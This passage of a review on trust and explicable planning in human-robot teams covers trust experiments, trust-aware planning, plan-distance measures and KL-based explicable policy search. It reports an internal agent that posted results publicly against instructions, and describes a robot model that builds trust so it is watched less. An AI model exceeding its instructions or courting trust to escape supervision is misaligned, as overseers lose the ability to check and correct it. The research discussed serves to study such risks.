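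No robot in the experiment kept to the plan and then failed, so the results don't show how much an expected failure reduces trust. The failure was also total, and a delay of a few minutes might have mattered less than the surprise. Participants couldn't rely on the robot less, because they had to stay close to it for cover. The silent robot never spoke at all, so it differed from the other robot in more than not explaining its turn, although Kox and colleagues point out that the routine updates had made no difference during training, when everything went to plan.

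### A detour that raised trust

Zahedi and colleagues got a contrary result. They asked 123 people to imagine advising their company on whether to buy a robot. Each person read about a task, filled in a trust questionnaire, watched one video of the robot at work and filled in the questionnaire again. In one version, the robot had to put a purple block in a bowl, and participants had read that it should always do its task in the easiest way. One purple block stood free and another lay under two red ones. Some participants saw the robot take the free block, while the others saw it move the red blocks aside to get the purple one underneath.

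Trust rose despite the robot's pointless detour, although the researchers' theory implied it should fall. The gain was large for questions about the robot's performance (a standardised effect of 1.21) and close to zero for questions about its process, or how it did the work (0.1). So people seem to have noticed the odd method, but it did not outweigh the robot's success. In another version, the robot failed to lift a heavy block and trust fell sharply. Zahedi and colleagues conclude that process matters less to trust once the robot has done the job.

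Participants' prior experience with the robot probably explains much of the difference from the two earlier experiments. The people buying the block robot had never seen it do anything, so even a clumsy success showed them that it worked. Lyons's and Kox's participants had already watched their robot carry out its plan, so a departure from that plan could only raise doubts until they learned the result. If this is right, a surprising success should help a new agent more than an established one, and it may hurt the established one while the result is still unknown. Nobody has tested this with the same robot and task.

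Errors may not affect trust in every member of a team equally. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) asked 166 people to imagine having a leg scan for blood clots and showed them a video of the technician at work. The technician made two errors or none, and either a reference book or an AI system checked the scan. The final scan was good in every case. They combined these data with data from an earlier study of academic advising, for a total of 323 people. The human expert's performance significantly affected all eight ratings of that expert. Among the 219 people who saw an AI system, it had no significant effect on trust in the AI or in the human-AI team.

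Kim and colleagues did not test whether the effect on ratings of the human was larger than the effect on ratings of the AI, and finding that only one effect was significant doesn't establish that they differ. The study suggests that observers don't readily lose trust in an AI because of the human errors it catches. But because the AI never made a mistake, the study cannot show that people keep trusting an AI that behaves oddly itself. It does count against a simple reading of the block experiment, because errors lowered trust here even though the final result was good.

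### What an explanation can repair

Explanations helped in both experiments where a robot left its planned path. In each case, the robot could point to something in the environment that its partner had missed. If a robot left the path because its priorities differed from its partner's, an explanation may reveal a disagreement the person had not known about.

*Trust violations due to error or choice* compares trust after a partner's mistake with trust after a partner's deliberate decision. Participants followed a virtual partner, either human or robotic, who led the way and warned of danger. After the participants ran into a hazard, the partner explained either that it had failed to detect the threat or that it had put the mission first and chosen the fastest route despite the risk. Admitting the error repaired all the dimensions of trustworthiness. Explaining the choice repaired only ability,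 and left benevolence and integrity damaged. It made no difference whether the partner was a human or a robot.

People are likely to accept "the hall is blocked" from the courier more readily than "I decided your parcel could wait", even if both are true. An agent may face the same difficulty when it refuses a request. Webb, Huang and colleagues, in *When Robots Say No*, suggest that teammates who work in different places, and so know different things about the situation, may doubt a robot's integrity when it declines.

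Designers can also explain an agent's behaviour before it surprises anyone. *Impact of explanation on trust of a novel mobile robot* tested such an advance explanation and measured reliance as well as trust. Supervisors had their own task, and the researchers measured neglect tolerance, which is how willing the supervisors were to work on that task while the robot acted by itself. On this measure, explanations helped offset the novelty of watching a new robot in an unknown environment. Whether an agent should explain its behaviour or simply do what the person expects is a planning decision with its own drawbacks.

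### Earning trust first and spending it later

If expected behaviour builds trust, and people who trust a robot watch it less, the robot might do best to behave as expected at first and efficiently afterwards. *Trust-Aware Planning* (Zahedi and Sreedharan, 2021) models this idea. A human supervisor gives a robot a series of tasks, and during each one either watches or does something else. A supervisor who sees something unexpected may stop the robot.

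A robot can't observe trust directly, and earlier models treated it as a hidden variable to infer from the person's behaviour. Zahedi and Sreedharan simplify matters by dividing trust into a few levels and assuming that the robot knows the current one, for instance because it asks. They leave the hidden version to future work. At each level the supervisor watches with probability ω, which gets smaller as trust rises. The robot chooses between the plan the supervisor expects, its own cheapest plan, and a compromise. Its choice changes the level of trust with these probabilities:

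| The robot's plan | Trust rises a level | Trust stays | Trust falls a level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully expected | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Not fully expected | 1 − ω | ω · q | ω · (1 − q) |

Here q is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher the closer the plan comes to the person's expectations. (At the top level, trust stays put where it would otherwise rise.) If nobody watches, even a bizarre plan builds trust, because the supervisor learns only that the job is done. The expected cost of a task is

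(1 − ω) · (cost if unwatched) + ω · (cost if watched)

where the second cost includes the work wasted before the supervisor steps in and a penalty for not reaching the goal. The robot then chooses a policy, in this case one type of plan for each level of trust, that minimises its total cost over time, with later costs counting for less.

In the courier example, people expect the robot to take the hall, which always takes nine minutes. The tunnel takes six if nobody is watching. Suppose a colleague who is watching always stops the robot two minutes into the tunnel, and the undelivered parcel counts as another ten minutes. The table uses the rates of watching that Zahedi and Sreedharan later estimated from their participants.

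| Level of trust | Chance that the colleague watches | Expected cost of the tunnel (minutes) | Cost of the hall (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 72% | 10.3 | 9 |
| 2 | 64% | 9.8 | 9 |
| 3 | 52% | 9.1 | 9 |
| 4 (highest) | 23% | 7.4 | 9 |

The robot should take the hall at the first three levels of trust and the tunnel at the fourth. It has more reason to take the hall early on if it plans ahead, because each trip through the hall raises the colleague's trust by a level, closer to the point where the tunnel is the better choice. If the colleague catches the robot in the tunnel, trust drops and the robot goes back to the hall for a while.

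Zahedi and Sreedharan tested the approach with 79 people, nearly all of them students, who each supervised a simulated robot for ten rounds. Participants earned 100 points when the robot reached its goal and lost 200 when it failed. In each round, they could either watch the robot and earn 50 points for stopping it if it went wrong, or label images for an extra 100. Participants who thought the robot was more than 60% likely to succeed could expect to score more by labelling. The map on their screen differed from the robot's map, so the robot's most efficient route looked wrong to them.

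One group had a trust-aware robot, which took the expected route at the two lower levels of trust and the efficient route at the two higher ones. The other groups had a robot that always took the expected route, always took the efficient route, or chose at random. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust in the last round was 0.74 for the trust-aware robot, 0.55 for the random robot and 0.39 for the always-efficient robot. Trust in the trust-aware and always-expected robots rose significantly over the ten rounds. Trust in the always-efficient robot barely changed, so repeated surprise seems to have kept trust from growing without reducing it much.

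The trust-aware robot also cost far less to run than the one that always did the expected thing, at 156 units on average against 3,170. That figure needs a closer look. The task for the highest level of trust had an expected route that cost 500 units and an efficient one that cost 19, while in the other three tasks the expected route cost at most 17. A robot that always behaved as expected earned high trust and was then stuck with the 500-unit route again and again. The direction of the result is believable, but its size mostly reflects that one map. (The reported spread for the always-expected group is also too large to fit the reported test statistic.)

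Another problem with reading this as a test of surprise is that in three of the four tasks the participants' map made the efficient route impossible, as if the robot were heading through a wall, and the instructions rewarded them for stopping a robot that did something invalid. The robot would have looked broken to them, which is closer to failure than a strange but workable detour is. The model also doesn't allow trust to rise when a person watches an unexpected plan succeed, although this happened with the purple block.

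The experiment links trust to reliance, which the video studies could not do. People at the lowest level of trust watched the robot in an estimated 72% of rounds, and those at the highest in 23%. The link is fairly loose, since people who barely trusted the robot still left it unwatched more than a quarter of the time. The tasks also differed from level to level, and the researchers excluded anyone who watched in three rounds or fewer, who may well have been the people who relied on the robot most.

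### Enough trust, and for good reason

The trust-aware robot benefits from being watched less, so it tries to increase trust. That is harmless if its own model is correct, as Zahedi and Sreedharan assume. But if the tunnel has flooded and the robot doesn't know, the more its colleague trusts it, the less likely they are to be watching. To address this danger, Zahedi and Sreedharan suggest that a robot unsure of its model should allow for a small chance of failing unobserved and attach a heavy penalty to it, so that it does not seek complete trust. An agent that always does what people expect may also lead them to rely on it too much.

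In the 2023 framework, Zahedi and colleagues define trust as appropriate when the person's estimate p equals the agent's real chance of success. If the courier delivers nine parcels in ten, its colleague should put that chance at 90%. By this standard, a surprise that lowers the colleague's estimate from 95% to 90% makes their trust appropriate. A fall in trust after odd behaviour, which experimenters tend to report as damage, may therefore be a correction.

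Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, aim instead for trust that is good enough for the task at hand, which they call "satisficing". The amount of trust needed changes during a mission. For example, a firefighter may let a robot search an empty building but not let it decide whether to help a civilian. Besides repairing trust after a mishap, a team can build trust, or dampen it when the robot is a poor match for the task. It can also lower the amount of trust it needs by giving the robot less autonomy and a person more control.

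In the courier example, letting the colleague take over partway reduces the loss from a failure from 30 points to 20. This lowers how sure they need to be of the robot from 70% to 60%, without anyone having to change their opinion of it.

People can trust a robot enough to rely on it even when that trust is not well founded. A colleague who believes that the robot succeeds 80% of the time will hand over ordinary parcels, even if the true figure is 50% and they would do better to walk. Webb and Hunt's framework allows for dampening trust in such cases, at least in principle, but someone first has to know the robot's real success rate, and perhaps nobody does in a new environment. Their chapter proposes the framework but does not test it as a whole.

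### Unexpected or forbidden

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal agent that was told to post its results only on the company's Slack. The agent instead followed the instructions of the benchmark it was working on and published them on a public website. After this and similar incidents, OpenAI paused internal use of the model, then restored limited access once it had added closer monitoring and other safeguards.

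Breaking an instruction is different from being unexpected, because what a person believes an agent will do may differ from what they have told it to do. The courier's first trip through the tunnel surprises its colleague but breaks no rule. If the colleague says "stay out of the tunnel" and the robot goes in anyway, it has disobeyed, even if it arrives early. If it does this every day, the colleague will come to expect it. The robot would then score highly on any measure of explicability based only on what people predict, even though it is still disobeying.

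In Kox and colleagues' experiment, the robot's silent turn off the route was both unexpected and a departure from an agreement. Participants had been told that it was crucial to follow the plan strictly because the helicopter pilot was working to it. Some of the lost trust may therefore have been a reaction to the broken agreement. The explanation about the dry river made the turn understandable, but the robot still didn't have permission to make it.

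Lyons and colleagues proposed two remedies, which Kox and colleagues endorse. The robot can ask permission before it departs from the plan, or the team can agree beforehand on the conditions under which it may act on its own. For example, the courier's colleague might tell it to use any open route, as long as urgent parcels go through the hall.

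## Explicable as close to the plan a person expects

The trust-aware robot could choose its own cheapest plan, the plan its supervisor expected, or a compromise between them. To find a compromise, a planner needs a number for how far each plan is from the expected one. Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues (2015), in *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*, proposed an objective that several later papers share. The agent should choose the plan π that minimises

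C_A(π) + α · dist(π, π_H)

Here C_A(π) is the plan's cost in the agent's model, π_H is the plan the person expects, and dist is how much the two plans differ. The reconciliation weight α sets how much task performance the agent gives up to be more explicable. If α is zero, the agent ignores the person's expectations, and if α is very large, it chooses the plan closest to them.

The agent can't simply carry out π_H, because the plan a person expects may be impossible or far too inefficient. *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior* (Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues, 2016) therefore uses the human's model only as a guide, and its planner searches only among plans that work in the agent's model.

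The distance between a plan and the one a person expects is hard to obtain. Zhang and colleagues learn it directly from people's comments on plans, without building the human's model. Kulkarni and colleagues build that model first, then compare its plans with those from the AI's own model.

### The courier's compromise

Perhaps the simplest distance is how much more a plan costs than the expected plan, according to the human's model. In the courier example, the person believes that the tunnel takes 12 minutes, the courtyard 8 and the hall 6. The tunnel therefore seems to waste six minutes, the courtyard two and the hall none. Adding α times these figures to the true costs gives the totals the robot compares:

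| Route | True cost + α · distance | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tunnel | 6 + 6α | 6.6 | 9 | 18 |
| Courtyard | 7 + 2α | 7.2 | 8 | 11 |
| Hall | 9 + 0α | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The robot takes the tunnel if α is below 0.25, because 6 + 6α is then less than 7 + 2α. It takes the courtyard if α is between 0.25 and 1, because 7 + 2α is then less than both 6 + 6α and 9. If α is above 1, it takes the hall, because 9 is then the lowest total. The courtyard is only slightly slower than the tunnel, the fastest route, and looks much less wasteful, though it is not the route the person expects.

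With this distance, an α of 0.5 means the robot will spend up to half a minute of real time to avoid a minute that would look wasted. α can be set according to the harm that surprise does. If the robot delays its colleague by two minutes when it appears from the tunnel, an α of one third makes the penalty for the tunnel two minutes as well. The robot then takes the courtyard, which scores 7.7 to the tunnel's 8.

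This assumes that a smaller departure from the expected plan does less harm. But a colleague waiting at the far end of the hall may lose the same two minutes if the robot takes any route other than the expected one. The team's total is then 8 minutes for the tunnel and 9 for either of the other routes, so the robot should take the tunnel, and the compromise has no advantage.

Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) point out in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* that using a cost difference also assumes that the agent knows exactly what the person thinks each action costs, and that the person judges plans by cost alone. The second assumption fails if the person dislikes the robot crossing a crowded courtyard, however quick that route is.

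### Asking what each action is for

Zhang and colleagues start from the idea that people understand a plan by seeing what its actions are for. A person watches the plan unfold and labels each action with the task or tasks it seems to serve, such as "collect" or "store". An action that gets no label is inexplicable. The plan's explicability score is

(number of actions with at least one label) / (total number of actions)

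If the courier makes ten moves and its colleague cannot tell what three of them are for, the score is 0.7. The share of unlabelled actions, here 0.3, can serve as the distance in the objective.

The person also says which task they expect next. Zhang and colleagues use these answers to calculate a separate predictability score, roughly the share of steps at which the person predicts the next task correctly.

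A planner considers too many plans for a person to label them all, so Zhang and colleagues trained a conditional random field to predict the labels. This statistical model labels a whole sequence together instead of one item at a time. Each action has features, such as its name and the state of the world after it. From plans that people have labelled, the model learns how well each label fits both the action's features and the previous label. For a new plan, it multiplies these measures of fit to find the most probable sequence of labels. A move towards a storage area is therefore more likely to be labelled "store" if the robot has just finished collecting something.

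The first tests used a simulated rover and no human participants. The rover collected resources, stored them and made observations on a four-by-four grid. The researchers gave it extra places to visit that an observer would not know about, so some of its moves looked like aimless wandering. An automatic rule replaced the human labeller and left a move unlabelled if it brought the rover no closer to finishing the job the observer knew about. After training on 1,000 plans, the model's predicted scores were generally between 50% and 150% of the rule's scores. This is a wide range, since a plan that the rule scored at 0.6 could have a predicted score anywhere from 0.3 to 0.9.

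The predictions were still good enough to guide a planner. Zhang and colleagues compared a standard planner, Fast-Forward, with a version that also used the predicted scores, on problems where the standard planner's plan was likely to look odd. The modified planner produced significantly more explicable plans in every trial. Zhang and colleagues say its plans were about 10% longer, but the step counts they report average out to an increase of 6.5%, ranging from almost nothing in one trial to 12% in another. Those counts come from the run in which the planner used only the predictability score.

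They then tested the method with people and a real robot that built towers from blocks. Some blocks were heavy and took the robot more effort to pick up, but they looked the same as the light ones. In one problem, the robot's lowest-effort plan was to leave a heavy block where it stood and stack the light ones on top of it. In the more explicable plan, the robot moved the heavy block, which took more effort.

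Thirteen people watched recordings of both kinds of plan for eight problems. They labelled each action and then rated how comprehensible the whole plan was from 1 to 10. Plans from the modified planner had an average explicability score of 0.98 and an average rating of 9.65, compared with 0.78 and 6.92 for the lowest-cost plans. Both differences were highly significant.

The ratings show that the share of labelled actions reflects something people notice about a plan as a whole. But the researchers picked test problems where the most efficient plan was likely to confuse people, so the gap would presumably be smaller across a robot's ordinary work. They also used only one label, "building tower", so labelling each action was a yes-or-no choice.

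*Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) describes a later method that also judges actions one at a time, but it uses rules instead of a learned model. The method assumes people expect an action if it follows directly from their order, if it usually goes with another action (as opening a door goes with walking through it), or if they have seen the sequence before. The robot uses the result to decide which actions to explain before it performs them.

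### Comparing two plans

Kulkarni and colleagues write the human's model in the same form as the agent's. It lists each action's cost, effects and preconditions, which must be true before the agent can take the action. They assume the person expects one of the lowest-cost plans in this model. They then find the expected plan closest to the agent's plan and measure the difference in three ways.

The action distance is the share of actions that the plans do not have in common. If A(π) is the set of different actions in a plan, then

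action distance = 1 − |A(π) ∩ A(π_H)| / |A(π) ∪ A(π_H)|

where the top of the fraction counts the actions in both plans, and the bottom counts the actions in at least one of them.

The causal link distance compares how the actions depend on one another. A causal link exists when an action makes something true that the next action needs. If L(π) is the set of links in a plan, then

causal link distance = 1 − |L(π) ∩ L(π_H)| / |L(π) ∪ L(π_H)|

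The state distance compares what is true after each step. The difference between two states s and s′, each a set of facts, is

d(s, s′) = 1 − |s ∩ s′| / |s ∪ s′|

If the longer plan has n steps and the shorter one m, then

state distance = (1/n) · [d(s₁, s′₁) + … + d(sₘ, s′ₘ) + (n − m)]

so every step that the shorter plan lacks counts as a complete difference.

The three distances can differ sharply. Suppose the courier robot plans to load the parcel, go through the tunnel and hand the parcel over, while the person expects it to load the parcel, go through the hall and hand it over. The plans share two of four actions, so the action distance is 0.5. In both plans, the trip puts the robot at the office, where it has to be to hand over the parcel, but this causal link starts from the tunnel trip in one plan and the hall trip in the other. The plans therefore share no links, and the causal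 link distance is 1. The state distance is 0 because the robot and the parcel are in the same place after each step in both plans. The receptionist, who sees the robot only at the office door, would see no difference. If the model also recorded where the robot was halfway, the state distance would rise to about 0.17.

The choice of distance can also change what the robot does. By the action distance, the courtyard is as far from the expected plan as the tunnel. A robot that used only this distance would take the tunnel for any α below 6 and the hall for any α above 6, and would never take the courtyard. Readers can therefore interpret a value of α only if they know which distance it goes with.

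Kulkarni and colleagues use people's judgements to decide how to combine the three distances. Participants mark each action in a plan as explicable or not, and the plan's score is the share they mark explicable, so the method predicts nearly the same quantity as Zhang's. The researchers then use regression, which fits a formula to data, to predict this score from the three distances. The best fit came from a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, each trained on a different random part of the data.

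### Why the search can't stop at the first plan

An explicability score can fall as a plan grows. Kulkarni and colleagues give the example of a car that turns left into a parking space, parks, and then switches on its left indicator. The score is 2 out of 2 after the first two actions, but the pointless signal lowers it to 2 out of 3. A score can also recover. If a plan starts with one puzzling action followed by nine sensible ones, its score rises from 0 to 0.9.

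This is a problem for a planner that builds plans one action at a time. When it minimises cost, it can safely abandon a partial plan that already costs more than a complete one, because further actions won't reduce its cost. It can't do the same when it maximises explicability, because a partial plan that scores badly may finish with the best score.

The researchers' solution, reconciliation search, sets a limit on cost. It extends the partial plan with the best predicted score, saves each complete plan it finds, and continues until it has tried every plan within the limit that doesn't revisit a state. If someone interrupts it, they can use the best plan found so far. However, the number of plans to try grows quickly as the limit rises.

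In this search, the cost limit serves the same purpose as α in the objective. With a limit of six minutes, the courier can only take the tunnel. With seven or eight minutes, the most explicable route is the courtyard, at least by the cost-difference measure, and with nine it is the hall. A limit may be easier to choose than a weight, because a manager can say how late a parcel may arrive without deciding what a minute of apparent waste is worth. But the robot may then use all the allowed time for a tiny gain in explicability.

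### A car and a delivery robot

To test the method on a simulated self-driving car, Kulkarni and colleagues recruited 20 licensed drivers. The researchers generated 40 plans for 16 driving problems, and four people judged each plan. Nineteen of the drivers judged eight plans and one judged seven, which gave 159 samples.

The drivers also answered eight questions about how such a car should behave, and the researchers built the human's model from the majority answers. For example, 16 of the 20 agreed that the car should stay in the centre of its lane unless it was changing lanes. The researchers therefore wrote a model in which the car couldn't accelerate while drifting sideways. They left out two questions on which opinion was nearly evenly split. (On another question, about four-way stops, their table of answers and their text disagree about which option won.)

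The random forest reached an R² of 0.90, meaning it accounted for about 90% of the variation in the drivers' scores, while a simple linear method reached 0.54. The researchers report these figures after training and tuning. A random forest can fit its training data closely and still do worse on new plans, so the tests with new problems are better evidence.

Ten people judged the plans for 13 new problems. On average, they scored the explicable plan higher than the most efficient plan on every problem. The explicable plan was less efficient in seven problems. In the other six it was equally efficient, so choosing well among equally efficient plans was enough to make the car easier to understand. The difference between two plans can be small. For example, a car that signals before changing lanes looks normal, but one that signals afterwards looks confused. Both plans contain the same actions,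 so their action distance is zero, and only a measure that is sensitive to order can distinguish them.

The second study used a real robot that carried drinks, parcels and electronic devices on a tray. This time, an expert wrote both models. The human's model assigned a high cost to carrying a drink and a device together because the drink might spill. The robot's lowest-cost plan carried both at once, while the explicable plan carried them separately, which took more trips. The researchers trained the regression on 40 samples and got an R² of 0.75. Nine people then judged plans for eight new problems and gave the explicable plans higher scores. However, the researchers acknowledge that a cup can tip over, so the observers may have preferred the explicable plan because it was better. In that case, the robot's own costs needed correcting.

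A robot can meet people's expectations by taking less efficient routes, but it then has to take them on every trip. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest changing the environment instead. In their example, a restaurant robot can't fit between two tables and has to go around, although customers expect it to go straight through. If the owner puts up barriers, which have to be paid for only once, customers will expect the longer route too. The choice of what to change also has to account for the robot's own efficiency, since locking it in a cage would prevent surprises too.

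In the courier's building, closing the hall would lead the person to expect the robot to go through the courtyard, which takes it seven minutes. This saves two minutes a run compared with always taking the hall. If closing the hall took the equivalent of an hour's work, the time saved would make up for it after 30 runs, not counting the inconvenience to everyone else who uses the hall.

### Explained is different from expected

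Both sets of experiments show that a planner can learn to produce plans that observers find more sensible, but they are weaker evidence that observers expected those plans.

Zhang and colleagues' rover example shows the difference between explicability and predictability. The rover has picked up a resource, and the observer expects it to go to the storage area next, but it moves away instead. The observer can see that the rover may be going to make an observation, so they label the move "observe" and it counts as explicable. The move still lowers the predictability score, because the observer's forecast was wrong. The observer leaves a move unlabelled only when the rover turns back for no apparent reason.

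Zhang and colleagues open their paper with a stronger example, in which a robot told to darken a room could close the blinds, switch off the lights or break the bulbs. They offer breaking the bulbs as the kind of behaviour an explicable robot should avoid. But anyone can see that breaking the bulbs darkens the room, so people could well label the action and give the plan a perfect score. Even if they left it unlabelled, a plan with nine ordinary actions and one broken bulb would still score 0.9, because the formula weights every action equally.

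The two approaches can give opposite results in the courier example. By cost difference, the tunnel is the least explicable route. But if the colleague sees the robot enter the tunnel with a parcel and thinks "it's delivering that", every action gets a label and the tunnel is perfectly explicable. Which measure is better depends on what the colleague needs. Labels can be enough for checking that the robot is doing its job, but a colleague who has to meet it along the way needs to predict its route correctly.

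Under definitions based on probability, the tunnel would be less explicable the less likely the person thought it was. Under a Bayesian definition, its explicability depends on whether it fits some account of the robot that the person already holds.

A model built from majority answers also describes a typical person, who may differ from the person working with the robot. In the car study, four of the 20 drivers did not agree that the car should keep to the centre of its lane, and the model was wrong about them. Leaving out the questions people disagreed on doesn't help, because the car will sometimes face those situations with a particular passenger.

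People differ even when they judge short written descriptions. In *Theory of Mind abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction*, Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) asked 100 people whether robot plans were explicable, legible, predictable or deliberately obscure. In most cases at least 69% gave the answer the researchers considered correct, so nearly a third may have disagreed.

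Verma and colleagues also tried using GPT-4 in place of human judges. Its answers were close to people's on straightforward questions. When the researchers added that the observer could not see the robot, the right answer was "can't say", but GPT-4 gave that answer in only one of 20 cases. The test used a 2023 version, so the result is weak evidence about current models. Anyone who wants to replace the human labeller with a newer model could start with the same check.

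Another objection is that both methods treat the person's expectation as fixed. Hanni and Zhang (2021), in *Generating Active Explicable Plans in Human-Robot Teaming*, note that people revise their expectations as they watch. They showed 60 people one of three schedules, 20 people per schedule, for a taxi that had to collect four guests. Distant guests paid twice as much. Participants had heard that it was early morning, and most assumed that traffic was light, but it was heavy.

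The most expected schedule was to collect all the distant guests. It had the worst payoff, at −2.4 against 5.2 for the best schedule, and it left people believing that the roads were clear. Another schedule was to collect one distant guest and then three nearby ones, which made people realise that traffic was heavy. Its payoff was 4.2, and by the researchers' measure it was only slightly less explicable than the most expected one. An agent that always does what people expect can therefore leave a mistaken expectation uncorrected and keep getting worse results because of it.

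### Plans that include the person

Participants in the studies by Zhang, Kulkarni and their colleagues were only observers. *Interactive Plan Explicability in Human-Robot Teaming*, by Zakershahrak, Sonawane and colleagues, extended the labelling method to plans that contain both human and robot actions.

A joint plan requires more modelling. The robot predicts the joint plan from its own model of itself and an approximate model of the person. The person predicts it from what they know about themselves and an approximate model of the robot. The objective has the same form, but it uses the cost of the joint plan instead of the robot's costs and measures the distance between the two predicted joint plans. If the person does something the robot did not predict, the robot replans from that point. It keeps a record of earlier actions because they affect how the person will interpret later ones.

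The researchers tested this in a simulated disaster response. The person had an old floor plan of a building and told the robot which marked location to visit next. The robot could see that debris had blocked some passages, so it sometimes took routes that looked wrong on the person's map. After each action, the person was asked whether it made sense. The researchers collected 34 runs for training and tried the method on four new problems.

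Joint plans from the new method had an average explicability score of 0.820, compared with 0.672 for plans from the standard Fast-Forward planner and 0.811 for plans that arose when people worked with a robot. The new method scored higher than Fast-Forward on two of the four problems and the same on the other two.

The scores are also hard to interpret because the researchers counted every human action as explicable, a choice they admit is debatable. If the robot makes six moves and two of them look odd, the plan scores 0.67. If the person also has to give four extra commands to keep the robot on track, eight of the ten actions count as explicable and the score rises to 0.8. A plan could therefore score better because it made more work for the person. Zakershahrak and colleagues left it to future work to test whether their plans reduce people's mental effort or how much the robot has to replan.

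## Explicable as matching how likely a person thinks each action is

Measuring the distance between two plans makes sense when the agent's actions reliably have the planned results. On ice or in a gusty wind they don't, and the same policy may produce a different path on every run. A person who knows this thinks some paths are likely and others unlikely, rather than expecting one exact path. To tell whether the agent's behaviour is explicable, researchers then have to compare the probability that the agent follows each path with how likely the person thinks that path is.

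Gong and Zhang built their method, explicable policy search, on this comparison. It needs a model of how people form their expectations and a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are.

### A person who usually predicts the best option

For the first part, Gong and Zhang assume that people are noisily rational. In the usual formula, an option becomes exponentially less likely as its cost rises:

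P_H(route) ∝ exp(−β · C_H(route))

C_H is the cost under the human's model of the agent, and ∝ means that the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1. The number β sets how rational the person is. If β is zero, they think every route is equally likely, and if it is very large, they are almost certain that the robot will take the route they believe is quickest.

Suppose β is 0.5 per minute for the courier's colleague. Each extra minute then makes a route about 39% less likely.

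| Route | Cost the person believes (minutes) | exp(−0.5 · cost) | Probability the person gives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | 6 | 0.0498 | 0.705 |
| Courtyard | 8 | 0.0183 | 0.260 |
| Tunnel | 12 | 0.0025 | 0.035 |

The colleague expects the robot to take the hall but would not be very surprised to see it in the courtyard, because they think that route is only two minutes slower. Gong and Zhang concede that the formula leaves out many cognitive biases.

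The second part is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. If the robot takes each route with probability p and the person expects it with probability q, then

D_KL(p ‖ q) = sum over routes of p · ln(p / q)

The divergence is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical, and positive otherwise. A robot that always takes the tunnel has a divergence of ln(1/0.035), or about 3.35. Always taking the courtyard gives 1.35, and always taking the hall gives 0.35. If the robot ever does something the person considers impossible, the divergence is infinite.

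Even the robot that always takes the hall scores above zero, because it is more regular than the person expects. Swapping p and q would make the same robot's divergence infinite, because it never takes two of the routes the person thinks are possible.

### The best policy can be a mixture

Gong and Zhang's agent looks for the policy that maximises

expected total reward − λ · D_KL(p_A ‖ p_H)

The reward measures how well the agent does its task. A trajectory is one complete run, recorded as a sequence of states and actions. p_A is how likely the agent is to produce each trajectory, and p_H is how likely the person thinks the agent is to produce it. The reconciliation weight λ has the same role as α had for plans. Both distributions should cover only what the person can observe, so for the receptionist at the office door they would cover arrivals, not routes.

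The courier makes only one choice, so its trajectory is just a route, and its reward can be the number of minutes with a minus sign. For a choice like this, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, use a formula that gives the best policy directly:

π(route) ∝ P_H(route) · exp(−C_A(route) / λ)

With λ = 2, the hall gets 0.705 · exp(−4.5), the courtyard 0.260 · exp(−3.5) and the tunnel 0.035 · exp(−3). The first two come to 0.0078 and the third to 0.0017. After scaling these values to sum to 1, the robot takes the hall on about 45% of trips, the courtyard on 45% and the tunnel on 10%.

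| λ | Tunnel | Courtyard | Hall | Average trip (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 6.0 |
| 0.5 | 49% | 49% | 2% | 6.6 |
| 1 | 21% | 58% | 21% | 7.2 |
| 2 | 10% | 45% | 45% | 7.8 |
| 10 | 4% | 30% | 66% | 8.3 |
| Extremely large | 3.5% | 26% | 70.5% | 8.4 |

This objective differs from the cost-difference distance for plans in letting the robot mix routes. If the robot had to pick one route and keep to it, the two would lead to the same choices, with α equal to β times λ. A λ of 2 matches an α of 1, where the courtyard and the hall tied under the cost-difference distance.

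However large λ is, the robot never always takes the hall. It still takes the tunnel about once in 28 trips, because the divergence is smallest when the robot's choices vary exactly as much as the person's expectations do. This makes sense if the person thinks the robot varies its route. But they may think it has one regular route and be unsure which, so that the 70.5% describes their own uncertainty. In that case, a robot that changed route from day to day would probably puzzle them more than one that always took the hall.

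Gong and Zhang considered a simpler score, the average probability that the person assigns to what the agent does. Always taking the hall would get the highest score. They rejected this score because they think the most explicable policy should produce each trajectory exactly as often as the person expects, so doing something too often counts against the agent as much as doing it too rarely.

They also say, correctly, that the penalty has no influence when the two distributions match exactly, but correcting the person's beliefs is not enough to make the distributions match. If the colleague learns the true times and is as noisily rational as before, they give the tunnel a probability of only 55%, since the courtyard is just a minute slower. With λ at 2, the robot's best policy is then to take the tunnel on about 71% of trips, so it gives up time to match an expectation that is uncertain but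 no longer mistaken.

### Learning the expectation from comparisons

In most settings, the agent doesn't know p_H. Two hidden things determine it: what the person believes each action will lead to, and which actions they expect the agent to choose. Write T_H(s′|s,a) for the probability, in the person's opinion, that action a in state s leads to state s′, and π_H(a|s) for the probability that they expect the agent to choose a. T_A and π are the true probability and the agent's actual policy. The probability of a trajectory is the product of these terms over all its steps, so its logarithm is a sum, and the penalty becomes

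−D_KL = average over the agent's runs of the sum over steps of [ln T_H + ln π_H − ln T_A − ln π]

Gong and Zhang's main idea is to learn the first two terms as a single function, the surrogate reward u_H. The agent then doesn't have to infer separately what the person believes about the world and what they think the agent wants.

On average, the last two terms are entropies. The entropy H of a set of probabilities is the average of −ln p, which is zero for a certain outcome and grows as outcomes become harder to predict. The agent therefore maximises the average of

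sum over steps of γ^t · [r_A + λ · (u_H + H(T_A) + H(π))]

where r_A is the task reward and γ is a number just below 1 that makes later steps count for less. Gong and Zhang acknowledge that this is an approximation, because the original penalty did not discount later steps.

The policy entropy, H(π), favours agents that vary their actions, and it produced the courier's mixture. Other reinforcement learning methods add the same term to encourage exploration. The environment entropy, H(T_A), is more unusual because it favours places where results are harder to predict. Gong and Zhang's intuition is that an agent's choices matter less in such places, so its path is more likely to match the expected one even if its policy doesn't.

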